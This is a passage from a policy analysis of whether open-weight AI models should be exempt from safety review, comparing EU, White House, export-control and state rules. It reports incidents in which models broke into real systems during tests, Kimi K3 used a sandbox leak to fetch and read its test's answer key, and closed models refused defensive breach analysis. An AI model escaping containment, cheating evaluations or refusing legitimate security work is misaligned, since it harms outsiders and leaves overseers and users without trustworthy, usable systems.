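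The administration has not published a reason for the exclusion. Ramkumar describes the framework as an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that officials may want more American open models after the recent attention to Chinese ones. Both explanations are plausible and resemble the EU's innovation argument. But they are journalists' interpretations, and nobody can test the government's justification until it gives one.

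### Whether the exclusion will last

Officials indicated from the start that the exclusion might be temporary. In *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) wrote that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that open-weight models might later have to undergo review if their capabilities jumped. About a week after the meeting, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to add them. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), open models could come under the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

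How soon that would happen depends on what "frontier-level" means. If officials compare each model with the best ones available at the time, an open-weight model that stays six months behind will never count as frontier-level. It would remain exempt even if it had the same capabilities that led the government to review a closed model six months earlier. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this problem. Trump's order seems to call for one, since the NSA's director has to set a threshold for cyber capability, but the phrase "state-of-the-art" in the reported definition suggests a comparison with other models.

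The choice of test would also matter. In Amazon's December 2026 comparison, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 73.3 on AutomationBench-AA, a public test of professional work, close to the 76.4 scored by Anthropic's closed model Fable 5.2. On Amazon's private set of very long coding tasks, Fable solved 72.6%, while the best open-weight model, Ergo, solved 20.5%. Neither test measures hacking, which the NSA's classified tests are meant to measure.

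It is still unclear whether the White House has made the change. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. More than a month later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers as an open question. Small open-source developers are probably the least likely to know. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left them out of the August preview, and that more than 25 organisations from left and right have asked the White House to publish the text. According to 高, Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, attended the meeting on 4 August.

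### Chinese open-weight models

Reports differ on whether the exclusion also covers Chinese models. Hess, Ramkumar and Xinhua describe it as an exemption for American open-weight models, which could imply that Chinese ones aren't exempt. Axios's account of the definition says that open models are excluded and doesn't mention nationality.

According to Ramkumar, only the makers of closed American models are asked to submit them for review under the framework, so a Chinese model falls outside it whether or not its weights are public. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework is a way for companies to cooperate before release, and that the government is dealing with the use of Chinese models separately.

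Axios also reports that, under the framework, nothing in it should count as restricting open models after their release. But that only limits how officials can use the framework, and they have considered other measures against Chinese models:

- In 2025 the administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
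- The Commerce Department considered the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US companies may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence.
- The NSA and the office of the National Cyber Director considered advising against the use of Chinese models.

In July, a senior official told reporters that further executive action on open-source models was possible because of concerns about China (Semafor, *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over allegations of copying American models. If it did, the reason would be the developer's nationality or conduct. American and Chinese open-weight models can be equally easy to misuse, so openness could not explain why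 only the American ones went unrestricted.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department published the first US export control on model weights, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule created a category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries.

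The category excluded "published" weights, following a principle much older than language models. US export regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on redistribution. Unlike the EU's exemption, this exclusion does not depend on whether people may use the model however they like or must pay for some uses. Ergo would probably count as published because people may redistribute it, even though its licence fails the Commission's test.

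The department also gave a reason specific to AI, judging that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It noted that the best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also to be exempt. This was consistent, because stopping a company from exporting a model makes little sense if anyone abroad can download a better one.

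Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. By then the department's second reason was already weakening, as open-weight models caught up with closed ones.

The Commerce Department did use export controls against closed models a year later. In mid-June 2026, 高 reports, it sent Anthropic a directive that forced the company to take two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, some of whom officials approved individually. Five Democratic senators then questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal had reported the end of the Fable ban by early August, when Ramkumar wrote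 about the framework.

Anthropic could comply because both models ran on servers, where it could disable them. Had it published the weights, the exclusion for published technology would have been a legal obstacle to such a directive, and Anthropic could not have recalled the copies. This gives open-weight developers an unintended advantage over closed ones, because once weights are public, the government loses the power it used against Anthropic.

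### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open-weight models. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million have additional duties. Neither threshold depends on how the developer releases the model.

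All of these developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The larger ones must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

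SB 53 accounts for open release only in one provision, which requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights against theft and tampering. This duty ends for a model once its weights are public, but the developer's other duties remain. An exemption for open-weight developers could also have freed them from filing incident reports and assessing risks, which they can still do at least in part.

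New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no exemption for open weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Both states spare small developers from many duties, whether their models are open or closed. The EU could have done the same if it wanted to protect small projects from paperwork. Under the AI Act, a large company can use the open-source exemption as long as its model stays below the systemic-risk threshold, while a small company can't use it if its licence doesn't qualify.

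### The rules side by side

| Rule | Test for the exemption | Duties lifted | Capability at which it ends | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(12) | AI system under a free and open-source licence | All duties under the Act | None; it ends for banned practices, high-risk systems and systems with transparency duties | Research, innovation and growth |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Free and open-source tool or component, but not a general-purpose model | Written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system | None | People who share components should not have a supplier's duties towards everyone who uses them |
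| AI Act, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) | Free and open-source licence, no monetisation, public weights and information | Documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model; EU representative | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission | Innovation and growth; transparency of open models |
| White House framework, unpublished | Model is not closed-source, according to press reports | Voluntary review of up to 30 days before release | None at first; later "frontier-level" capability, according to press reports | None published |
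| US export rule of January 2025, never enforced | Weights are "published" | Export licence for weights of models above 10^26 FLOP | None | Benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No exemption for open weights | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

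## The case for equal treatment at equal capability

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, published his case for reviewing open-weight and closed models alike on 13 August 2026, nine days after officials presented the White House framework to companies. He attributes the exclusion of open models partly to a campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He credits open models with promoting competition and thinks the campaigners were right to oppose a ban, which he calls a terrible idea. But he sees no reason why open models should therefore be exempt from rules for reducing risk.

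### MacCarthy's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The government should review highly capable models because their ordinary use poses significant and foreseeable risks.
2. Open-weight models of similar capability pose the same risks.
3. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision, which doesn't affect the reason for the review.
4. Therefore the government should review open-weight models too.

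MacCarthy argues that any good reason for supervising closed models applies to open ones as well. He makes little effort to prove that the government should review either kind, and he grants that some people doubt the need for oversight or doubt that this administration can be trusted with it. People with very different views of regulation can therefore accept his argument, but the government could also meet his demand for consistency by reviewing neither kind.

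The words "ordinary use" also matter because MacCarthy relies more on accidents than on criminals stripping out safeguards, the source of much of the worry about open weights. In such an accident, someone gives an AI agent a legitimate job and the agent breaks into another company's computers to finish it. That could happen whether the agent runs on Meta's servers or on a customer's.

However, his evidence comes from tests. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, pointed out that the break-ins by the three companies' models all happened in internal evaluations, not during customer use. A model that attacks a stranger's network during a hacking exercise might also do so while sorting invoices, but the exercise doesn't show how likely that is.

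MacCarthy also argues that if the United States made its safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market, it would have something to offer China in talks on AI risk. By exempting open models, it would lose that leverage, since many leading Chinese models are open.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Spark 1.2

MacCarthy's main example compares the closed Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during testing, with version 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to publish. He thinks both needed the same testing. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes the break-in in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Irregular, the outside testing firm, was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Nobody had blocked internet access, and Muse Spark exploited a security flaw in a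 real organisation's systems.

The comparison needs three qualifications. Muse Spark 1.1 could not have gone through the White House review before its release, because Meta launched it on 9 July, almost a month before the framework was ready. The exclusion also exempts a company only from the government's review, and Meta can still test its own models. Muse Spark 1.2 might have fallen outside the review even if Meta had kept it closed, because the framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks the published version behind the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Equal treatment at equal capability would exempt a weaker model from review whether or not its weights were public.

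The accident also happened during a test, so more testing wouldn't by itself have prevented it. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's letter addresses the problem more directly by calling for federal testing standards, rules on containing models during evaluations and a duty to disclose what goes wrong. The letter doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, and there is little reason to do so for these duties, because a company that tests a model in a badly sealed environment endangers outsiders in the same way whether or not it plans to release the weights.

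In August Meta promised to release the weights of version 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026), but it published them, as Muse Spark Open, only on 15 October. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. According to the model card, a document published with the weights, the training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without outside filters. Lambert estimates that the training lowered the model's score on a general performance index by one point.

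So Meta did not treat open release as a reason to skip safety work, but it chose the thresholds, ran the evaluation and decided the model had passed. When it published the weights, it put detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would follow "soon". Anyone who finds a serious problem in that report will do so after the weights have spread. Independent reviewers would have had time to check the model first, since about nine weeks passed between the earlier promise and the release, and the White House review takes at most 30 days.

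### The Kimi K3 incident

MacCarthy admits that the most disturbing incidents involved closed models. To show that open ones can misbehave too, he cites Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the firm Frontier Security was testing the model's skill at defending computer systems. The sandbox, a test environment that should have been sealed off, had an open connection to the internet. Kimi explored its surroundings and found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then downloaded the test's answer key from there and read the solution.

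"Escape" is a strong word for this, since the model used a connection that the sandbox allowed. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier Security called the connection a leak in the sandbox, while the UK's AI Security Institute, whose software Frontier had used, held the software's users responsible.

The incident does support MacCarthy's claim that open models can go wrong in the same way as closed ones. Kimi pursued its goal by a route its testers hadn't intended, much as Muse Spark did, and it would presumably have cheated just as readily if Moonshot had not published the weights.

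These episodes are weaker evidence that the risks are equally large. Kimi cheated on a test, while the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organisations. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, still considers Kimi more worrying, because anyone could already download it, whereas the American models were unreleased or had deliberately lowered safeguards. But the models had different tasks in different environments, so the episodes don't show which is most likely to misbehave. If the answer key had been on a private server, Kimi might have attacked that server too.

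### Identical duties or identical protection

MacCarthy's article supports two different rules. He wants Muse Spark 1.2 to go through "the same rigorous testing procedures" as 1.1, which suggests identical duties. He also wants every company to reduce risks to acceptable levels, which suggests identical protection for the public, even if companies have to achieve it in different ways. The two rules lead to different requirements when a duty depends on the company controlling the model.

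| Duty | Identical duties | Identical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Both models take the same tests | Both models must stay below the same level of risk, and testers also fine-tune the open one |
| Monitoring use | Both developers must watch all users, which is impossible once people run their own copies | The open-weight developer must show that the model is safe enough without monitoring |
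| Withdrawal | Both developers must be able to switch off every copy, which only a closed model allows | The open-weight developer needs stronger evidence before release, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards |

A law that imposed every duty on both open and closed models would in effect ban open weights, an outcome MacCarthy opposes. California's legislators faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The bill covered the largest models, open or closed, and required developers to be able to shut them down. After open-source developers objected, legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

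The EU's systemic-risk duties and California's SB 53 already treat open and closed models alike where the stakes are highest, with no exemption for open weights. Lawmakers in both places evidently thought equal duties were workable, at least for testing and reporting.

Meta, which publishes model weights, sets the same risk thresholds for open and closed releases in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and promises a safety report for each. If it opens a model that it first released as closed, it updates the report. The tests depend on what outsiders will be able to do with the model. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can only send it requests. For an open-weight model, or one that customers can fine-tune through an API, it also considers attackers who can train the model further, and it tries such training itself to see how capable the model could become.

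The difference can decide whether a release goes ahead. In Meta's cyber tests, a model counts as "moderate or lower" risk if it solves fewer than 75% of simple capture-the-flag challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Suppose that all the challenges are equally hard and that a model has an 11% chance of success on each independent attempt. Its expected score is:

1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 69%

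If fine-tuning raised the chance per attempt to 14%, the score would be:

1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 78%

Meta could offer this model through an ordinary API, but it would provisionally rate an open release as "high" risk and hold it back until it had run harder tests. If those tests confirmed the rating, Meta could publish the weights only with safeguards that brought the risk back down, even against people who can retrain the model. Requiring the same level of protection can therefore block an open release of a model while allowing a closed one.

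Requiring equal risk is more defensible than requiring identical procedures, because the public cares about how much danger it faces, but it is harder to enforce. An official can easily check whether a company ran a particular test, but must use judgement to decide whether two different sets of precautions leave the same risk. SB 53 requires large developers such as Meta to publish a framework, but Meta chooses its own thresholds and makes that judgement itself.

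### Whether release is only a business decision

MacCarthy is right that companies have commercial reasons for opening or closing a model. Lambert reports, for example, that Muse Spark Open's licence requires a company earning more than $20 million a month to have a separate agreement with Meta, and that other developers use similar terms to get a share of the revenue from firms that host their models.

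But publishing weights also permanently changes who controls the model. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will have it, and he describes a balance of power as "the foundation of safety". On that view, opening a model is a business decision, but more importantly a political act that affects everyone.

Meta treats the choice between open and closed release partly as a matter of safety. A few days before it released Muse Spark Open, it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to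 keep their most powerful models secret.

MacCarthy's description of release is therefore too narrow, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. He needs only the weaker claim that publishing the weights doesn't remove the reason for a review. Handing control to everyone who downloads a model makes it more important to know beforehand what the model can do. Anyone who thinks release justifies an exemption has to show that the benefits of spreading that control outweigh the value of reviewing the model first.

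### Whether equal capability means equal risk

Capability tests measure what a model can do when nothing holds it back, while the danger to the public also depends on who can use it and what safeguards they meet. A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 illustrates the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carried it out a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far weaker than the best closed ones:

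- On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, Kimi never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.
- In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

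The evaluators had switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions keep those safeguards. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi than from a closed model that scores much higher, if the closed model's safeguards hold. But people do get past safeguards, and a criminal who did might get more help from the stronger model.

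The gap in cyber capability between open and closed models shrank in 2026, according to the UK institute's analysis described in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). As the gap narrows, differences in safeguards and control will account for more of the difference in risk.

Open and closed models of equal capability differ less in their risk of accidents than in their risk of misuse. In its framework, Meta distinguishes deliberate attacks, which it expects mainly after a release, from loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a system or shut it down. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely however a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. The developer of a closed model can still limit the damage by spotting a problem early and correcting the model for everyone, but only if someone is monitoring it. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta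 Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not monitored their tests in real time.

If two equally capable models pose unequal risks, the open-weight one is riskier because its safeguards are easier to remove and its developer has less control over its use. This counts against identical duties, which might protect the public too little when the weights are public, but it doesn't support an exemption.

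### Before and after release

MacCarthy's argument is strongest for testing before release, because open-weight and closed models don't yet differ in any way that matters to a tester. Both are on the company's servers, outsiders can examine them there, and the developer can still fix the model or cancel the release. They differ only in how the developer plans to release them. An exemption based on that plan fails the relevance test unless its defenders have a weightier reason, such as the benefits of open models.

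Tech Brew suggests that the exclusion may exist because a safety review achieves little if anyone can later remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The distillation point is weak because distillation produces a second model without safeguards and leaves the first unchanged. A better answer is that Trump's order tells officials to measure cyber capability, and a model that can break into a network still can after someone removes its safeguards. The ease of removing safeguards is a good reason not to rely on tests of how often an open-weight model refuses requests, but it doesn't make capability tests pointless.

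The Kimi evaluation also shows that such tests are practical. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported their results on 23 July, but called them preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model had forced them to be selective in their testing. A government that wanted a thorough review would need more than eleven days, or a rule that makes the developer wait. The institutes could only report their findings, and by early August anyone could download the weights.

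The case for identical duties weakens after release, because Meta can monitor and correct Muse Wonder but not downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail its review and to enforce the ban through download sites and cloud companies, which would put much of the work on firms other than the developer.

Incident reporting falls in between. A developer can report accidents in its own tests, such as the Muse Spark 1.1 break-in, however it plans to release the model. But Frontier Security, not the developer, Moonshot, revealed that Kimi K3 had cheated. A reporting requirement that applied only to developers could miss such incidents, so the requirement would also have to cover companies that host or test open-weight models.

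## The case for lighter rules on open weights

Some defenders of lighter rules argue that publishing the weights removes the reason for a duty. For example, if anyone can inspect a model, its developer may not need to describe it to the authorities. Others accept that the reason still applies but think a benefit of open weights, such as lower prices, matters more.

These arguments need different evidence. One is that the reason for a duty no longer applies, which is wrong if the authorities still lack something the duty would have given them. The other is that a benefit outweighs the duty, and this justifies an exemption only if the benefit depends on it. An ambulance may arrive too late if it keeps to a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, but an open-weight model might lower prices just as much if its developer had to complete the required paperwork.

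### Whether weights replace documents

EU legislators excused open-source developers from some documentation partly because they considered open models transparent already. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined what developers disclose in practice. The study covered the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It searched their model cards for keywords from the risk categories that NIST, the US standards agency, uses for generative AI. It also checked whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

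| What the researchers looked for | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Fields specifically about safety | 376 | 75.2% |
| A keyword on information security | 288 | 57.6% |
| A keyword on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 256 | 51.2% |
| A keyword on harmful bias | 183 | 36.6% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

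Counting keywords can overstate how well a model card documents risks, because a card can mention a risk without giving any useful information about it. Chae and colleagues found that developers often warned in safety sections that a model "may generate harmful content" but didn't explain how it had been tested or when its safeguards failed. Many developers also left out which other models had influenced theirs, for instance by generating its training data. A company building on such a model can't work this out from the weights.

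The study is a limited test of the exemption. The developer of a harmless model may have no reason to mention nuclear weapons in its model card, and the sample contains no closed models, so the study can't show that open developers document their work worse than closed ones. But even if open developers document their work as well as closed ones, the transparency argument requires public weights to come with the information that the duty would have produced, and often they don't. The EU exempts only developers who publish some information, so those with the emptiest cards may not qualify.

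Chae and colleagues found no sign that users demand good documentation for the models they rely on, though defenders of lighter rules might argue that they will. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more. Meta and Google used many of the keywords, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few.

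*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their handling of misuse. Publishing the weights counts for only one indicator. The five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight closed developers, but the higher average is due to IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half. A rule that took public weights as proof of transparency would treat DeepSeek and IBM alike despite their different scores.

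Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, blame this kind of mistake on the habit of calling a whole system open or closed. They divide an AI system into eight components:

- computing power
- data
- source code
- weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request
- operational controls and records
- the applications built on the model
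- the people who do the work

A developer can open some of these and keep others closed, and opening each one has its own benefits and risks. The three authors criticise the AI Act for oversimplifying openness, and NTIA for focusing almost entirely on weights.

Their breakdown suggests a better-fitting exemption, one that would excuse developers from documenting whatever they have already published. Ai2, for example, could refer officials to the training data and code it released with Olmicro. A developer that published only weights would still have to describe its data and training. A consistent law would give a closed developer the same relief for any component it made public.

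### What outsiders can inspect

Publishing the weights lets outsiders learn a great deal by running the model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are easier to evaluate, whereas only a company's own staff can examine the inner workings of a closed one. Downloaded weights also stay the same. A company can change a closed model without notice, and *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) notes that nobody can then replicate a study that used the earlier version. If a developer reports a suspiciously good test result for an open-weight model, any laboratory with enough hardware can check it years later.

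Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare open-weight models with open-source software, where programmers around the world find and repair faults. They think the comparison holds for finding faults, since independent researchers can look for bias or dangerous advice and publish what they learn. It is weaker for explaining and repairing faults. If a model overuses "delve", outsiders can guess that the habit comes from Nigerian English in its training data, but they can't confirm it without the data. They can fine-tune the model, but they can't retrain it from scratch or change its basic design.

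Being able to inspect a model doesn't mean that anyone will. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts so many models that it struggles to find those that break its rules. Tests that involve fine-tuning a model are also expensive to run. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. The criteria are the researchers' own, but a government that relied on voluntary scrutiny would depend on tests that few people seem to run.

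A more basic problem is that outsiders usually begin inspecting a model when the developer publishes its weights. Pre-release testing is meant to find dangers earlier, while the developer can still cancel the release. Public scrutiny therefore fails the relevance test as a reason to skip pre-release testing. It is a better reason to relax later duties, such as repeated reports on a model's performance, because officials can measure that themselves.

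### Who answers for a modified model

Defenders also argue that responsibility should pass to whoever modifies or deploys an open model. This is reasonable for duties that depend on a particular use. A hospital that adapts a model to summarise patients' records knows which patients it treats and which mistakes would hurt them, while the developer may not know that the hospital is using the model.

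The argument is weaker for flaws that were in the model from the start. In their 2024 article, Nobel and colleagues point out that a company that finds such a flaw may have to ask the original developer to fix it, much as a customer of a closed model would. The hospital also has to know what it is taking responsibility for, including what data went into the model and how it failed in testing. So if responsibility passes to those who use the model, the developer has more reason to document it for them.

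Responsibility can also be lost when a model is modified, since someone who fine-tunes away its refusals seldom takes on the developer's duties under the EU's rules. Private agreements don't solve this problem. Chae and colleagues doubt that acceptable use policies are enforceable unless the licence includes them, because American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 don't allow limits on use, and most of the 500 models in their study had such a permissive licence.

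If responsibility passes to the deployer because the deployer chooses the use, then consistency requires that it also pass when companies build products on closed models, which they sometimes fine-tune through an API. Open weights differ because the developer loses control of the model, but that excuses the developer only from duties that require control, not from duties covering work it finished before release.

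### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, a large group of companies set out the benefits of open models in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. He thought the letter was clearly meant to head off a ban or limits on open-weight models. Some of the letter's arguments are older. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, a 2023 policy brief led by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani credited open models with checking market concentration, speeding up innovation and allowing independent scrutiny. The brief also raised the separate question of how much danger open models add to what already exists.

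The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but think prohibition is the wrong response. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not ask for an exemption from safety testing, and they praise openness for allowing rigorous evaluation. But they don't define "premature", and they favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A critic of pre-release review could cite that phrase against it, because such a review is meant to find dangers before they cause harm.

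Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive is closer to the signatories than the public argument suggested. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) says the company has never advocated a ban and calls open-weight models "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants mandatory safety testing. This follows from his condition, since someone has to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

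Open weights have real benefits. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host it, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition among them pushes the price toward the cost of computing. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, costs roughly a fifth as much as leading American models and performs within one percentage point of them. Open weights are less certain to increase competition between model developers. Nobel and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2's weights to build a rival to Llama 3, because Meta had kept the training data private.

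Open weights also allow people to use AI without sending their data to a developer. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting possible diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. Running a model locally also avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, for which a delay of a few tens of milliseconds can be too long.

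A copy on the user's own machine also keeps working if the developer changes its terms or goes out of business. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments should especially value this, because no supplier can withdraw a model whose weights they hold. The companies that lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 would probably value it too.

Brookings gives an example of an open-weight model being used for defence. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. These models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then used a version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened.

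All these benefits could in principle outweigh a duty, so they pass the relevance test at least in part. The next table covers three of the other tests.

| Benefit | Fit | Consistency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and lower prices | Some licences restrict who may host a model, but the White House exclusion reportedly covers any model that isn't closed | Small closed developers also compete with the largest companies | Large companies can use free releases to strengthen their own position |
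| Repeatable research | Researchers need fixed weights, but not the commercial rights that the EU requires | A closed developer could keep old versions available to researchers | Researchers seldom get the training data |
| Privacy | People who use an open model through a host still send it their data | A closed developer could install its model on a customer's machines | The developer can't warn users it doesn't know about |
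| Independence from suppliers | Only users who can run the model themselves are fully independent | A closed developer could guarantee access by contract | If the model proves dangerous, nobody can withdraw it |
| Defensive security | Many open models are too weak to help investigators | A closed developer could give vetted investigators a version that refuses less | Attackers get the same model |

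Independence from the supplier is the clearest example of why the comparison should include the drawbacks of open weights. Users can't lose the model through a supplier's decision because no one can withdraw it, even for a good reason. A defender who counts this permanence as a benefit must also count it as a risk.

### Small closed developers

Suppose a government exempts open-weight models because they compete with the products of a few very large companies. Writer, a business software company that sells access to its Palmyra models through an API, competes with those companies too. It is far smaller than Meta or Amazon, both of which have published the weights of recent models. An exemption for open weights would help Meta and Amazon but not Writer.

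A defender can reasonably answer that Writer, a small closed developer, adds one more supplier, while an open release lets any number of companies host the model, adapt it and build products on it without negotiating with its developer. The open release makes a different contribution to competition, and a larger one if many companies use it, so the defender can favour open weights over developers like Writer without contradiction.

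But this answer changes who should qualify. If the point is that anyone can host the model, the exemption should require a licence that allows it. The EU's exemption does, and Ergo and Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify. The answer also gives the defender little reason to exempt a start-up that publishes its weights but attracts no hosts. And anyone who objects to a rule because it is too expensive for small companies has to extend the objection to Writer, since its lawyers and testers cost the same whether or not it publishes its weights.

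Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, goes further and rejects competition as a ground for exemption. He argues that open releases have not broken up the dominance of a few companies and sometimes reinforce it. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at Ai2, is mainly concerned with copyright, privacy and contracts, where the people harmed are often not those who benefit from cheaper models. Cheaper AI services do not compensate an author whose books a developer used without permission. His objection is weaker for paperwork, because an exemption there mostly burdens officials, who have to find the information elsewhere.

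### What a benefit can excuse

The scope test distinguishes paperwork from safety testing. If an open-source developer doesn't have to write a technical file for the authorities, an official may have to spend longer finding out how the model works. A modest benefit could outweigh that. If a developer skips a safety test and the model turns out to be good at breaking into hospitals' computers, the harm could be much greater, and the developer can't take the model back.

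Most of the benefits would also survive a test. Take a company that pays $100,000 a month for a closed model and could switch to an open one at a fifth of the price, as in R Street's comparison. A 30-day review would cost it a month of savings:

$100,000 − $20,000 = $80,000

That is a real loss for many companies, but it happens once per release, whereas a ban would cost the company $80,000 every month. Defenders who cite the whole value of open weights when arguing against a review are counting benefits that the review would only postpone.

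The benefits disappear only if the model fails the test and the government or the developer then cancels the release. Someone could still argue for releasing it, perhaps because it would help attackers a little and defenders a lot. That may be right in some cases, but making the argument requires knowing how dangerous the model is, which the test measures. Benefits to the market can therefore be a reason to release a model despite a poor result, but they are not a good reason to skip the test.

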